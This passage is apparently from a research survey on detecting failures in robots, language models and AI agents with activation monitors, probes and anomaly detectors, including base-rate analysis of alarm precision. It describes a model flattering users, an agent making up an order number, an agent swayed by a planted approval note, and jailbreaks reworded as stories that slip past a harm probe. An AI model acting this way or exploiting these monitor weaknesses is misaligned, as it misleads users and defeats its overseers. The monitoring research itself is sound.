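It is tempting to conclude that detectors trained on failures cope with new tasks while distances from normal operation do not. But the distances in this table also use failed runs. Each is the distance to the successful runs minus the distance to the failed ones:

score = d(e, successes) − d(e, failures)

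The experimenters adapted logpZO in the same way. They trained one copy on successes and another on failures, then subtracted one copy's score from the other's. The table therefore compares different ways of using the same labels, so Mahalanobis distance's fall from 0.803 to 0.675 is not evidence against training only on normal operation.

The subtraction can even hide a new failure. In the example with two activations, a normal run at (0, 0) scores 0 − 3 = −3. A new failure at (−3, 0), on the opposite side from the recorded failures, scores 3 − 6 = −3, the same as the normal run. Without the subtraction, the new failure would score 3, the same as a recorded failure.

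Much of the Mahalanobis distance's fall also comes from the smaller simulated benchmark, where its AUROC went from 0.884 on known tasks to 0.528 on new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across left-out tasks. Without that benchmark, its average AUROC falls from 0.776 to 0.723, and the feedforward network's falls from 0.787 to 0.757. The network still does better on new tasks, but by about 0.03 instead of 0.11.

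*SAFE* comes closest to comparing detection with and without failure labels in the last row of the table. The detector in that row samples ten possible movements from the robot model in the same situation and measures how much they vary. It has no training tasks to overfit, so it does about equally well on known and new tasks. On new tasks it trails the feedforward network by 7 percentage points. This gap can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the network also uses activations, while the variation measure uses only movements.

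The new tasks in these tests didn't necessarily bring new kinds of failure. When π₀-FAST failed on the main simulated benchmark, its activations ended up in much the same region whatever the task. *SAFE* links this to one common failure, in which the robot's movements become unstable and its arm moves into strange positions. OpenVLA more often froze or shook in place. A detector that has learned to recognise unstable arm movements in seven tasks can reasonably be expected to recognise them in an eighth.

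On the real robot, the tasks were more varied and the activations of failed runs did not cluster in one region. The feedforward network's AUROC fell from 0.868 on known tasks to 0.642 on new ones. The paper suggests that failures in such different tasks have little in common. If so, the detector works on a new task only to the extent that the robot fails in familiar ways, and the real-robot result is the better guide to how it performs on unfamiliar failures.

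The detector may also recognise difficult situations instead of failures. With π₀-FAST on the main benchmark, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had barely moved. Such early warnings are useful, but they can't help with a failure that begins in a situation the robot usually handles well. Runs that looked promising but ran out of time were also hard to detect, and the person who marked when each run failed often saw nothing wrong with them until the end.

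### The same tasks with a new disturbance

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, kept the tasks the same and changed the disturbance. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, 20 times each. With clear camera images it succeeded in 57 of the 100 runs, and with a black rectangle over part of the image it succeeded in 17. They then fitted a logistic probe to the activations from runs with the rectangle to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

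On failed runs with the rectangle, the probe ranked the last 15 steps before a failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Mahato and Ren then replaced the rectangle with a camera disturbance that shifts the image and leaves blank edges. They did not refit the probe, and its AUROC fell to 0.689. A simpler monitor, which only measures how far the activations lie along the line from the average successful run to the average failed one, scored 0.654 with the rectangle and 0.635 with the shifted image. Much of the probe's advantage over this monitor was specific to the rectangle. When they added the successful runs to the test with shifted images, the simpler monitor scored slightly higher than the probe (0.731 against 0.725).

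The 0.972 overstates the probe's ability for other reasons too. The runs used for fitting and testing began from the same positions and used the same random seed. The probe may also have learned to detect how far a run had progressed, because a failure without a visible mistake counts as happening at the time limit. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that a signal of task progress, or of poor image quality in general, could explain why some of the probe's ability carried over. A third disturbance, which altered the colours, caused no failures in 100 runs, so it couldn't test the probe.

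This is still a mild test of novelty. The rectangle and the shifted image may both have led to the kinds of failure that the experiment recorded, in which the robot dropped things, picked up the wrong object or stalled. The probe lost most of its advantage over guessing even though the tasks, the starting positions and probably the kinds of failure stayed the same. A detector that measured distance from clear, successful runs might have done even worse, because it could have flagged the 17 runs in which the robot succeeded despite the rectangle, but the experiment did not include one.

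### Modelling safe answers in language models

The most direct comparison comes from language models. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, gave a supervised probe and a detector trained only on safe answers the same sparse autoencoder features. The team, at ETH Zürich, wanted a detector that would not depend on a list of harms, because new attacks keep appearing. Their starting point is that similar safe inputs tend to activate the same few features, so a detector can ignore most of the others. One of their two methods works as follows:

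1. The model answers about 206,000 safe prompts, and the team records one layer's activations at the last token of each answer. The prompts cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and ordinary instructions, along with harmless examples from the safety benchmarks and the model's correct refusals.
2. A sparse autoencoder trained on these activations turns each one into a vector z of 16,384 features, most of which are zero.
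3. A clustering algorithm sorts the safe vectors into 50 to 200 clusters. The centre μ of each cluster is the average of its members.
4. The team finds the features that are active most often across all the safe data and keeps between 25 and 400 of them, depending on the model. This set is the mask.
5. For a new answer, the detector finds the nearest centre and adds up the differences from it over the features in the mask:

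score = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, for the features j in the mask

In an example with four features, the mask keeps the first three, and the two centres are at (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0). A new answer at (2, 0, 4, 1) is nearer to the first centre. It differs from that centre by 3 on the third feature and by 1 on the fourth, but the mask excludes the fourth, so the answer's score is 3.

The other method learns a separate mask for each cluster and, for some models, adjusts the autoencoder slightly to suit the cluster. Its score is the adjusted autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activations.

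Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on about 314,000 unsafe examples per model. These came from three collections: requests for harmful content, hateful language, and attacks produced by eight methods. The table gives results for the five larger models, with hit rates at a threshold that flags 5% of safe answers.

| Model | Supervised probe | Common mask | Learned masks | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture |
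|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AUROC* | | | | | |
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 |
| *Hit rate* | | | | | |
| Ministral 8B | 96% | 68% | 69% | 46% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 46% | 45% | 41% | 38% |
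| Qwen3 8B | 96% | 43% | 58% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 95% | 54% | 72% | 42% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94% | 26% | 64% | 64% | 62% |

The probe's AUROC is between 0.97 and 0.99, and the two new methods, which do without unsafe examples, score between 0.86 and 0.94. The gap is much larger when the methods are compared at the same false-alarm rate, where the probe misses 4% to 9% of the unsafe answers and the better of the two new methods misses 28% to 54%. On a smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.982, and neither new method reached 0.80.

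The new methods also improve little on older ones. Their AUROCs on the five larger models average 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.903 for a Gaussian mixture on the plain activations. Chen and colleagues argue that a successful detector must use the small set of features that each neighbourhood of safe inputs shares. But in one of their own comparisons, the average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790 when they gave each cluster its own mask of frequent features, which follows the idea more literally than a common mask.

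The mask also keeps only the features that are common in safe answers, so the score would leave out a feature that becomes active only for harmful answers. Within the mask, safe and unsafe answers in the same cluster mostly activate the same features, so the detector has to tell them apart by how strongly those features respond.

The new methods also rely on unsafe data more than their design suggests. The team chose settings such as the number of clusters and the size of the mask by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to calculate. These settings greatly affect performance. On Qwen3, with 100 clusters, a mask of 50 features gives an AUROC of 0.378 and a mask of 200 gives 0.915. On Ministral, with a mask of 200 features, increasing the number of clusters from 50 to 100 lowers the AUROC from 0.914 to 0.768. A designer with only safe data might have picked a setting that did worse than guessing.

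Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much safe data the method needs. The error from having a limited sample shrinks roughly like √(K · m / n), where n is the number of safe examples, K the number of clusters and m the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster. The autoencoder's 16,384 features matter only for finding the right mask, and the data needed for that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The result assumes clusters of similar size and treats clustering errors as a separate term. It explains why a detector can learn what safe answers look like despite the huge number of features. It doesn't show that harmful answers look different from safe ones, which depends on the harmful answers, just as detection in the two factories depended on the failures.

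### Harm and deception probes outside their training data

The supervised probe was trained on labelled unsafe examples, and Chen and colleagues treat its score as an upper limit on what a detector could achieve with the unsafe data available in advance. Their comparison therefore measures the value of labels for known harms, but not how well the probe would detect a category of harm missing from its training. A direct test would train the probe on harmful requests and attacks, for example, and then measure how much hateful language it catches. If it caught less than the detectors trained on safe answers, those detectors could be worth using despite their lower scores on known harms.

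Google DeepMind partly tested whether a detector recognises new failures by trying its probe for cyberattack requests on Gemini against forms of attack that were absent from the probe's training. The probe handled known jailbreaks but missed many attacks rewritten as stories. The harm was the same in both, so a change of form can defeat a probe even when its training examples cover that kind of misbehaviour.

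Deception probes can also fail to generalise because they learn something that merely accompanies deception in the training examples. The earlier work on pressure-testing such probes found that some respond to instructions to deceive even when the model's answer is correct. A probe like that could do very well in tests where deception always follows such an instruction, then miss a model that deceives without one. To fix this, the training data would have to include cases where only the instruction or only the deception is present, since more examples of the same sort would not help.

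### Adding a small number of labels

Detectors trained on safe answers can also struggle with novelty, because new harmless material can look as odd as an attack. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two harmless collections absent from training, one of everyday sentence completions and one of helpful conversations. The AUROC of the method with a common mask fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 on the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rate the harmless answers as more anomalous than the unsafe ones. With a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe answers, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones.

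They then corrected the scores using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, along with half of the held-out safe data. The correction leaves the detector itself alone and adjusts its score s separately in each cluster c:

g = a_c · s + b_c

The labels determine a_c and b_c. For a cluster with few labelled examples, both stay close to the values fitted to all clusters together. Suppose a harmless conversation and an attack both score 10 but fall into different clusters. If a is 1 for both clusters, and b is −8 for the harmless conversation's cluster and 3 for the attack's, the corrected scores are 2 and 13.

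The results were much better, as the next table shows. The ranges cover all six models, and the last column uses the same threshold as before.

| Detector | AUROC | Hit rate | False alarms on new harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mask, uncorrected | 0.265–0.750 | 0–30% | 12–92% |
| Common mask, corrected | 0.962–0.986 | 68–98% | 0.2–4.1% |
| Learned masks, corrected | 0.976–0.990 | 84–98% | 0–0.7% |
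| Supervised probe | 0.953–0.981 | 80–95% | 1.7–7.0% |

One percent amounts to roughly 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 harmless ones per model. Even around ten labelled examples of each kind raised the AUROC of the method with a common mask to between 0.73 and 0.89.

The correction presumably works so well largely because unsafe examples and new harmless ones are concentrated in different clusters. On each model, two to nine clusters contain half of all the unsafe examples, and one to three entirely different clusters contain half of the new harmless ones. A few labels are therefore enough to show which clusters are likely to contain unsafe examples, which makes the corrected detector partly a classifier of known harms.

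The labels also come from the same collections as the test, so neither the unsafe examples nor the harmless ones are new. The result is good evidence that operators should use whatever labels they have, but it doesn't show whether the detector would catch a harm that nobody has labelled. If a new attack fell into a cluster that the labels had marked as harmless, the correction would lower its score and make the detector less likely to flag it. Leaving one of the three unsafe collections out of the labels and measuring the hit rate on it alone would show how often this happens.

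## Whether activations say more than chosen signals

Chen and colleagues gave the same features to a supervised probe and a detector trained on safe answers, so their comparison showed what labels add. Naagarajan and Streif instead kept the training data fixed and varied what the detector watched in customer-service agents. They concluded that an operator who can read an agent's activations should rely on them. If that holds generally, designers have little reason to keep choosing signals such as run length or the number of repeated tool calls.

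### Different signals from the same successful runs

Their main test, part of a benchmark they call SILENT-Bench, uses 660 airline and retail runs on τ-bench. The agent is Llama 3.1 8B, and another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, plays the customer. The activation detector, described at the start, scores a run by how far its most unusual step lies from successful runs. It compares each successful run only with other successful runs.

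A designer might pick most of the competing signals. Cycle detection checks for repeated tool calls and near-identical messages. Tool-order rarity is the share of moves from one tool to another that never occur in successful runs, plus how often the agent calls the same tool twice in a row. The text embedding signal turns the agent's wording into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average successful run. The judge, a language model called Mistral Small 24B, reads the transcript and estimates the probability of failure. The table gives AUROCs.

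| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Cycle detection | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Tool-order rarity | 0.619 | – | – |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The activations' lead over transcript length and the text embedding is too large to be due to chance. Step count comes closest to the activations, and Naagarajan and Streif report no significance test for that comparison. The 95% intervals overlap, at 0.71 to 0.86 for activations and 0.65 to 0.78 for step count. The two perform almost equally well on the airline runs, where failing agents tend to work longer before they give up. The activations' advantage over step count comes from the retail runs, where failing runs are no longer than successful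 ones, but only 18 retail runs succeeded.

The first column should also be read with care because the two domains fail at different rates. In retail 442 of 460 runs failed, compared with 154 of 200 for the airline. Ranking every retail run as more suspicious than every airline run would alone give an AUROC of 0.73 on the combined set, which is higher than step count's. The separate columns are safer to use, and activations do well in both.

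The activation score partly reflects the length of the run. A longer run has more steps, and so more chances for one to be very unusual. If each normal step had an independent 2% chance of passing the threshold, a run of five steps would raise a false alarm 10% of the time and a run of fifteen steps 26% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the score that transcript length predicts, the AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. So activations contain some information that length doesn't, but a designer could have obtained the rest by measuring length.

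Taking the maximum may not be the best way to combine steps. It was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets, and averaging the three most unusual steps often did better. The researchers chose the maximum in advance and kept it, so their figures are a little conservative.

### Tool errors, wording and a judge

Two other chosen signals look weak, but their scores come from a different, smaller set of 165 runs, of which 21 succeeded. On that set, checking for tool errors had an AUROC of 0.684, searching for phrases that signal giving up had 0.594, and activations had 0.781.

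The text embedding scored 0.805 there, slightly ahead of the activations, with GPT-4o playing the customer. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-32B and kept the agent's settings the same, the text embedding fell to 0.547, while the activations rose to 0.810. The choice of simulated customer therefore determined whether text looked slightly better than the activations or useless. It is hard to know which model behaves more like the real customers a monitor would face.

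The judge did worse than guessing. It labeled 99% of the runs as failures and gave successful runs a slightly higher average probability of failure (0.955) than failed ones (0.937). It had no access to the database that determines the outcome. Advani also tried five judges with five kinds of prompt on a later version of the benchmark, and none had an AUROC above 0.65. A judge that could inspect the database and was given the task's requirements might do much better, but it would then be checking the outcome directly.

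Detectors based on activations and on wording also catch different failures. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items from order #W0000000, a number it had made up. The request was worded like any other, so the text detector did not flag it, but the activations were far from normal. On the smaller set of runs, both detectors flagged 62 of the 144 failures, only the activation detector flagged 18, only the text detector flagged 28, and neither flagged 36.

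Simpler checks could also have caught the made-up order, which weakens it as a case for activations. The shop's system replied that no such order existed, so an ordinary error log would have recorded the problem, and a designer could easily require that every order number appear earlier in the conversation. Failures are harder to detect when no tool returns an error. Naagarajan and Streif compared 73 such failures with 62 error-free successes. The activations' AUROC was 0.624, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.72. The text embedding had 0.582, which is compatible with guessing. Operators most need something better than an error count for these failures, and the activations are only modestly useful for detecting them.

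Activations do have the practical advantage of tolerating failures in the reference runs. When failures made up 30% of the supposedly successful runs, the activation detector did as well as before, while the text embedding's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Most steps in a failed run are normal, so failed runs barely change the average over steps. The text embedding has one vector per run, and the wording of a failed ending directly affects its average.

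### Confident wrong answers

In most of the customer-service failures, the agent stops early. To test a different kind of failure, the researchers gave agents a calculator and either school mathematics problems from GSM8K or questions about financial tables from FinQA. A failure here is a confident wrong answer. The table again shows AUROCs.

| Task and model | Successful runs | Activations | Text embedding | Transcript length |
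|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 29 of 100 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 852 of 1,319 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 24B | 233 of 300 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 32B | 256 of 300 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| FinQA, Llama 8B | 58 of 191 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| FinQA, Qwen 7B | 74 of 191 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| FinQA, Mistral 24B | 97 of 191 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

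Naagarajan and Streif emphasise that activations beat the text embedding in six of the seven rows. Compared with transcript length, activations do better in four rows, the same in one and worse in two. Most of the scores are also lower than for customer service, presumably because an agent that has miscalculated goes on working much as usual. For a new model and task, a designer would need some recorded failures to be confident whether activations or transcript length works better.

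### Why no single feature was enough

If a few features carried the useful information in activations, a designer could set alarms on those. Naagarajan and Streif looked for such features with eighteen sparse autoencoders of different sizes. They counted a feature as a sign of failure if it was active on more than 10% of failing steps and less than 1% of successful ones. In their main comparisons, they found one such feature on τ-bench, three on FinQA and none on either of two GSM8K datasets. The best single feature on τ-bench had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the full distance. Randomly chosen directions in activation space did about as well as the best learned features.

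One would expect this pattern if a failure shifts many activations slightly. Suppose there are 400 independent features and each moves by 0.3 standard deviations in a failed step, some up and some down. Each feature alone has an AUROC of only 0.58, so someone inspecting them one by one would discard them all as too weak. The distance adds up the squared deviations of all 400, so it can be computed without knowing which way each feature moves, and its AUROC is about 0.81.

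So picking a single feature by hand looks like a poor strategy for these failures, but I would not extend that conclusion to every hand-picked feature, because the autoencoders had very little to learn from.

On τ-bench, the autoencoder had 8,192 features but only 261 successful steps to train on, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs on about 206,000 answers. A larger autoencoder might have found a clear feature for giving up. A chosen signal also doesn't have to be a feature of the network. Step count is a single number too, and its AUROC of 0.716 on the main set is higher than that of any single feature in these tests.

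Naagarajan and Streif's comparison of the distance with a supervised probe is not evidence against failure labels either. The probe had 4,096 weights to fit and only 21 successful runs among its examples. It also used the average of the activations over each run, while the distance was taken from the run's most unusual step.

### Naming the faulty step

An operator who knows that a run failed will usually want to know where. The step that the activation detector scores highest is a natural candidate. To test whether this step is where the run went wrong, Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run to find the decisive step, checking at each point whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. If the airline agent cancels a reservation that it should have moved, for example, and no correct action can restore it, the cancellation is the decisive step.

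The agent took a step that made success impossible in only 66 of the 596 failed runs in the main set. In the rest, it stopped while the customer's request could still have been carried out. For these runs, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

A rule that names the last step of every run, without reading any of it, therefore does extremely well. On the smaller set it was right in 88% of failed airline runs and 96% of failed retail runs, and in 67% of airline runs by the larger Llama 70B. The step with the most unusual activations was the labelled one in 53%, 12% and 31%. Naagarajan and Streif propose that researchers report the difference:

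lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that uses position alone

For the first airline set, the lift of the activations is 0.53 − 0.88 = −0.35. This negative lift doesn't show that agents really go wrong at the last step. When the researchers kept only failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, the best position rule was right 44% of the time and a random guess 43%. There were only 38 such failures, and many runs were short enough to make guessing easy. The last-step rule succeeds because of the labels, so a method's accuracy on those labels means little unless it beats that rule.

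Labels of this kind can also make a good judge seem inaccurate. An open model asked to find the decisive step chose early mistakes and agreed with the label in 41% of the first airline set. Once the prompt explained that giving up counts as the decisive step, the model agreed with the label in 85% of the set.

### Learning the course of a successful run

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents OAT, a more ambitious method for finding faulty steps from activations. OAT learns how activations change over a successful run, whereas the distance detector treats each step separately. It is trained on about 100 successful runs by Qwen3.5-27B on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools.

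1. For each step, OAT averages the activations in the model's last layer over the step's text and compresses them to 64 numbers.
2. It draws a smooth curve X through the steps of the run. Position along the curve, u, goes from 0 at the user's request to 1 at the last step.
3. A small neural network f determines how an internal state z responds as the curve moves:

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) dX(v)

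4. From z, OAT reconstructs the activations at each step. Training makes the reconstructions of successful runs as accurate as possible, and the squared error at a step is its anomaly score.

The integral adds up many small updates. With one number instead of 64, if the curve moves by 0.2 while f is 1.5, z changes by 0.3. The starting point z(0) depends on the request, so two runs can begin in the same state and take different successful routes. Another network, the gate, damps movements of the curve unlike those in training, so that an unfamiliar task doesn't distort the whole reconstruction.

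OAT assumes that the run has failed and only looks for the steps responsible. It also needs the run's total length, because u measures the fraction completed. In this form, the method is better suited to finished runs than to the real-time use Yeh and colleagues hope for.

They tested OAT on 88 failed MCP-Atlas runs, in which they had labelled every step that contributed to the failure, and on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run in Who&When has one label, which marks the earliest decisive error. OAT flags either the three steps with the highest scores or every step that scores higher than 80% of the steps in held-out successful runs. An isolation forest, one of the alternatives, splits the data at random and treats a step as unusual if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest.

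| Method | MCP-Atlas, F1 | MCP-Atlas, AUROC | Who&When, F1 | Who&When, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAT, threshold | 0.435 | 0.629 | 0.211 | 0.758 |
| OAT, top three steps | 0.420 | 0.629 | 0.225 | 0.758 |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.589 | – | – |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.411 | 0.569 | – | – |
| Random step | 0.255 | 0.529 | 0.137 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4o | 0.212 | 0.509 | 0.151 | 0.566 |
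| GPT-5 | 0.181 | 0.515 | 0.152 | 0.584 |
| First step | 0.116 | 0.469 | 0.115 | 0.535 |

OAT clearly beats the prompted models, though GPT-5 was easy to beat on MCP-Atlas because it did worse there than picking a step at random. The prompt asked for likely errors without explaining which kinds the annotators had counted, and the airline judge shows how much such an explanation can matter. OAT takes 7 milliseconds per MCP-Atlas run, or about a second if the activations have to be extracted afterwards, compared with 40 seconds for GPT-5.

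The two older methods score each step on its own, so comparing OAT with them is a better test of the claim that the course of a run matters. OAT's F1 is only 0.024 higher than theirs. Most of its advantage over the prompted models on MCP-Atlas therefore seems to come from learning what normal activations look like rather than from modelling how they change.

Neither test includes a rule that always picks the last step. Yeh and colleagues compared OAT with picking the first step or a random one, and picking the first step is easy to beat if errors tend to come late. In one of their examples, the agent pages through a long list of code changes and wrongly concludes at step 16, the labelled error, that the one it wants isn't there. OAT misses this error but gives steadily rising scores to steps 5 to 15. That could mean that the search was going badly, as the researchers suggest, or that scores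 tend to rise towards the end of any run. Comparing OAT with a last-step rule would help to distinguish these explanations.

Naagarajan and Streif report results on Who&When for rules that always blame the step at a fixed position. Blaming the last step works poorly, but other positions do better. In the larger part of the collection, naming the second step is right 26% of the time. In the smaller part, the best fixed position is right 13% of the time. Combined, these give an F1 of about 0.22, level with OAT, without using the content of any step. However, the positions were chosen using labels, which OAT did not have. OAT also ranks all the steps in a run, which a fixed position can't do, and its AUROC of 0.758 may reflect real skill. But its F1 alone is no evidence that it can recognise an error.

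OAT's performance on Who&When also depends on an adjustment that makes the new activations vary in the same way as those from MCP-Atlas. OAT computed this adjustment from the test runs, though without their labels. When it computed the adjustment only from other runs in the collection, it did worse on every measure and was about as good as GPT-5. In 68% of the runs, the first step that OAT flagged came before the first labelled error. Yeh and colleagues take these early flags as a sign that OAT finds where trouble begins, but if the labels are right, they are false alarms.

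### Do the original computations matter?

GPT-4o produced the Who&When runs, and its activations are not public, so OAT ran the transcripts through Qwen3.5-27B and used that model's activations instead. On MCP-Atlas, OAT lost only a little accuracy when other models supplied the activations. The small loss is surprising if activations are useful because they record what the agent was computing when it made its mistake. A second model's activations don't record that computation, although they may represent the text in a way that makes mistakes easier to find.

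Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this directly. In their main task, a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and decides whether its author was in the wrong, answering only A or B. The prompt also contains the user's opinion. The researchers kept the cases where the model agreed with the user and ran each one again without the opinion. As a simple test for flattery, the monitor has to tell whether the answer would have been different without the opinion.

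The monitor is a small set of trained adjustments to the model's own weights. They switch on only after the conversation ends, so the activations from the conversation stay as they were, and the adjusted model then answers a yes-or-no question about them. The researchers trained one monitor on the original conversation and three more on substitutes. The first substitute paraphrases the anecdote, the second puts the same text into a single message with tags showing who wrote what, and the third repeats the conversation exactly after a note that it is a replay. All four monitors had to predict what happened in the original. The table gives AUROCs for four models.

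| What the monitor uses | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same conversation after a note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased anecdote | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gap between the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Untrained model's own report | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

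The original computations improved on the strongest substitute by at most 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B the gain was 0.004, and its interval includes zero. The largest gain, for Qwen3 32B, matters more than its size suggests, because the best substitute already ranked about 96% of pairs correctly and the original computations removed roughly a third of the remaining errors.

The result shows that the model's activations when it rereads a conversation are nearly as informative as those from the first time. It doesn't show that a monitor could do as well from text alone, because all three substitutes are still activations of the same model. The researchers also recreated the original activations by running the saved text through the model again, and monitors trained on the recreated activations did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live ones. Anyone with the model's weights and an exact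 transcript can do the same.

Exact wording matters more. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, partly because it can change what the model does. For Qwen3 14B, the correct label differed between the original and the paraphrase in about one case in six. All the monitors did worse on these cases, and Oldfield and colleagues report that access to the original computations often helped most there.

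The gap between the two answers is a clear example of a chosen signal. It is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers. The theory is that a model which barely preferred the user's answer would probably have given the other one without the user's influence. This number needs no training, and on Qwen3 32B it scored within about 0.013 of the monitor that could use everything.

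That result did not hold up in the second task, where an agent reviews a proposed code change and a planted note tells it that a human has already approved the change. The monitor has to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. The original computations again added about 0.01 over the best substitute. The gap between the answers had an AUROC of 0.82 on Gemma 4 12B, slightly above the trained monitor's 0.80. On Qwen3 14B, the gap had an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.94 for the monitor, although the gap had reached 0.92 on that model when the question was about flattery.

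## When an alarm is worth raising

The monitor that predicted whether an agent would have rejected a code change had an AUROC of 0.94 on Qwen3 14B. AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks cases, regardless of how often the system fails. An operator deciding what to do about an alarm also needs to know the failure rate, because how much the alarm is worth depends heavily on it.

Let π be the share of runs that fail, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. In N runs, the monitor flags h · π · N failures and f · (1 − π) · N good runs. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels out:

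precision = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

Naagarajan and Streif apply this formula to a detector that combines activations, the agent's wording and tool errors. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful customer-service runs, the detector caught 63% of the failures. The table shows what these rates imply for 10,000 runs.

| | 5% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 316 | 63 |
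| Failures missed | 184 | 37 |
| Good runs flagged | 950 | 990 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Precision was 0.98 in the test itself because 144 of the 165 runs failed, leaving only 21 good runs for the detector to flag by mistake. A stricter threshold helps a little. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector catches 58% of failures, and precision rises to 0.38 if 5% of runs fail and 0.10 if 1% do.

The same formula is easier to use when written as odds:

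real alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) · h / f

The detector affects only the last ratio, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 6.3 at the 10% setting. If 1% of runs fail and an operator wants half of the alarms to be real, this ratio has to be 99. With a hit rate of 63%, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.64%, and a threshold strict enough for that would also catch fewer failures.

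A detector with a good AUROC can still raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the scores of good runs and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.90. A threshold that flags 1% of good runs then catches about 30% of failures. In 10,000 runs with 100 failures, that gives about 30 real alarms and 99 false ones.

Low precision may still be acceptable. The rule that Anderson and colleagues used for their metacognitive loop would justify 63 real alarms and 990 false ones if the benefit of catching a failure is more than about 16 times the harm of a false alarm. That could easily be true if a person spends a minute checking whether a customer got the right flight. It is unlikely to be true if the monitor stops every flagged run, because it would interrupt 990 customers whose requests were going well. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to rank runs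 for human review, with a threshold that depends on how many alarms the staff can handle.

### The same problem in network security

Security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagines a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. The detector therefore has to find 20 records among 1,000,000, or two in every 100,000.

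If the detector catches every intrusion and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day alongside two real ones, and precision is about 66%. With a hit rate of 70%, precision is still 58%. But if the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to about 2% even with a perfect hit rate. When failures are this rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than catching the last few failures.

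Axelsson also considers how operators respond to false alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. Operators of a detector with low precision would therefore come to ignore its real alarms too. If so, the hit rate in use is lower than the one researchers measure, because some correct alarms go unread.

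An agent that fails in 1% of its runs is a much easier case than Axelsson's network. The network is more comparable to an agent with rare, serious failures, such as the earlier example of one that wrongly deletes data once in 10,000 runs. With a hit rate 6.3 times the false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 1,600 would be real for that agent.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, observe that machine learning was rarely used to detect network intrusions despite extensive research. They argue that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks where machine learning does well. Errors have serious consequences, ordinary network traffic is very diverse, and a detector can find something unusual without being able to tell an operator what it means. All three problems also apply to a detector that learns only from an agent's normal runs.

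A Stanford lecture that cites their paper recommends narrowing the detector's scope and preferring classification to outlier detection. Narrowing the scope can help a lot with rare failures. If the agent deletes anything in only one run in 100, and the monitor checks only those runs, one in 100 of them is a failure. With the same detector, precision rises from one in 1,600 to about one in 17. But somebody has to decide that deletions matter, so this improvement comes from choosing an indicator in advance.

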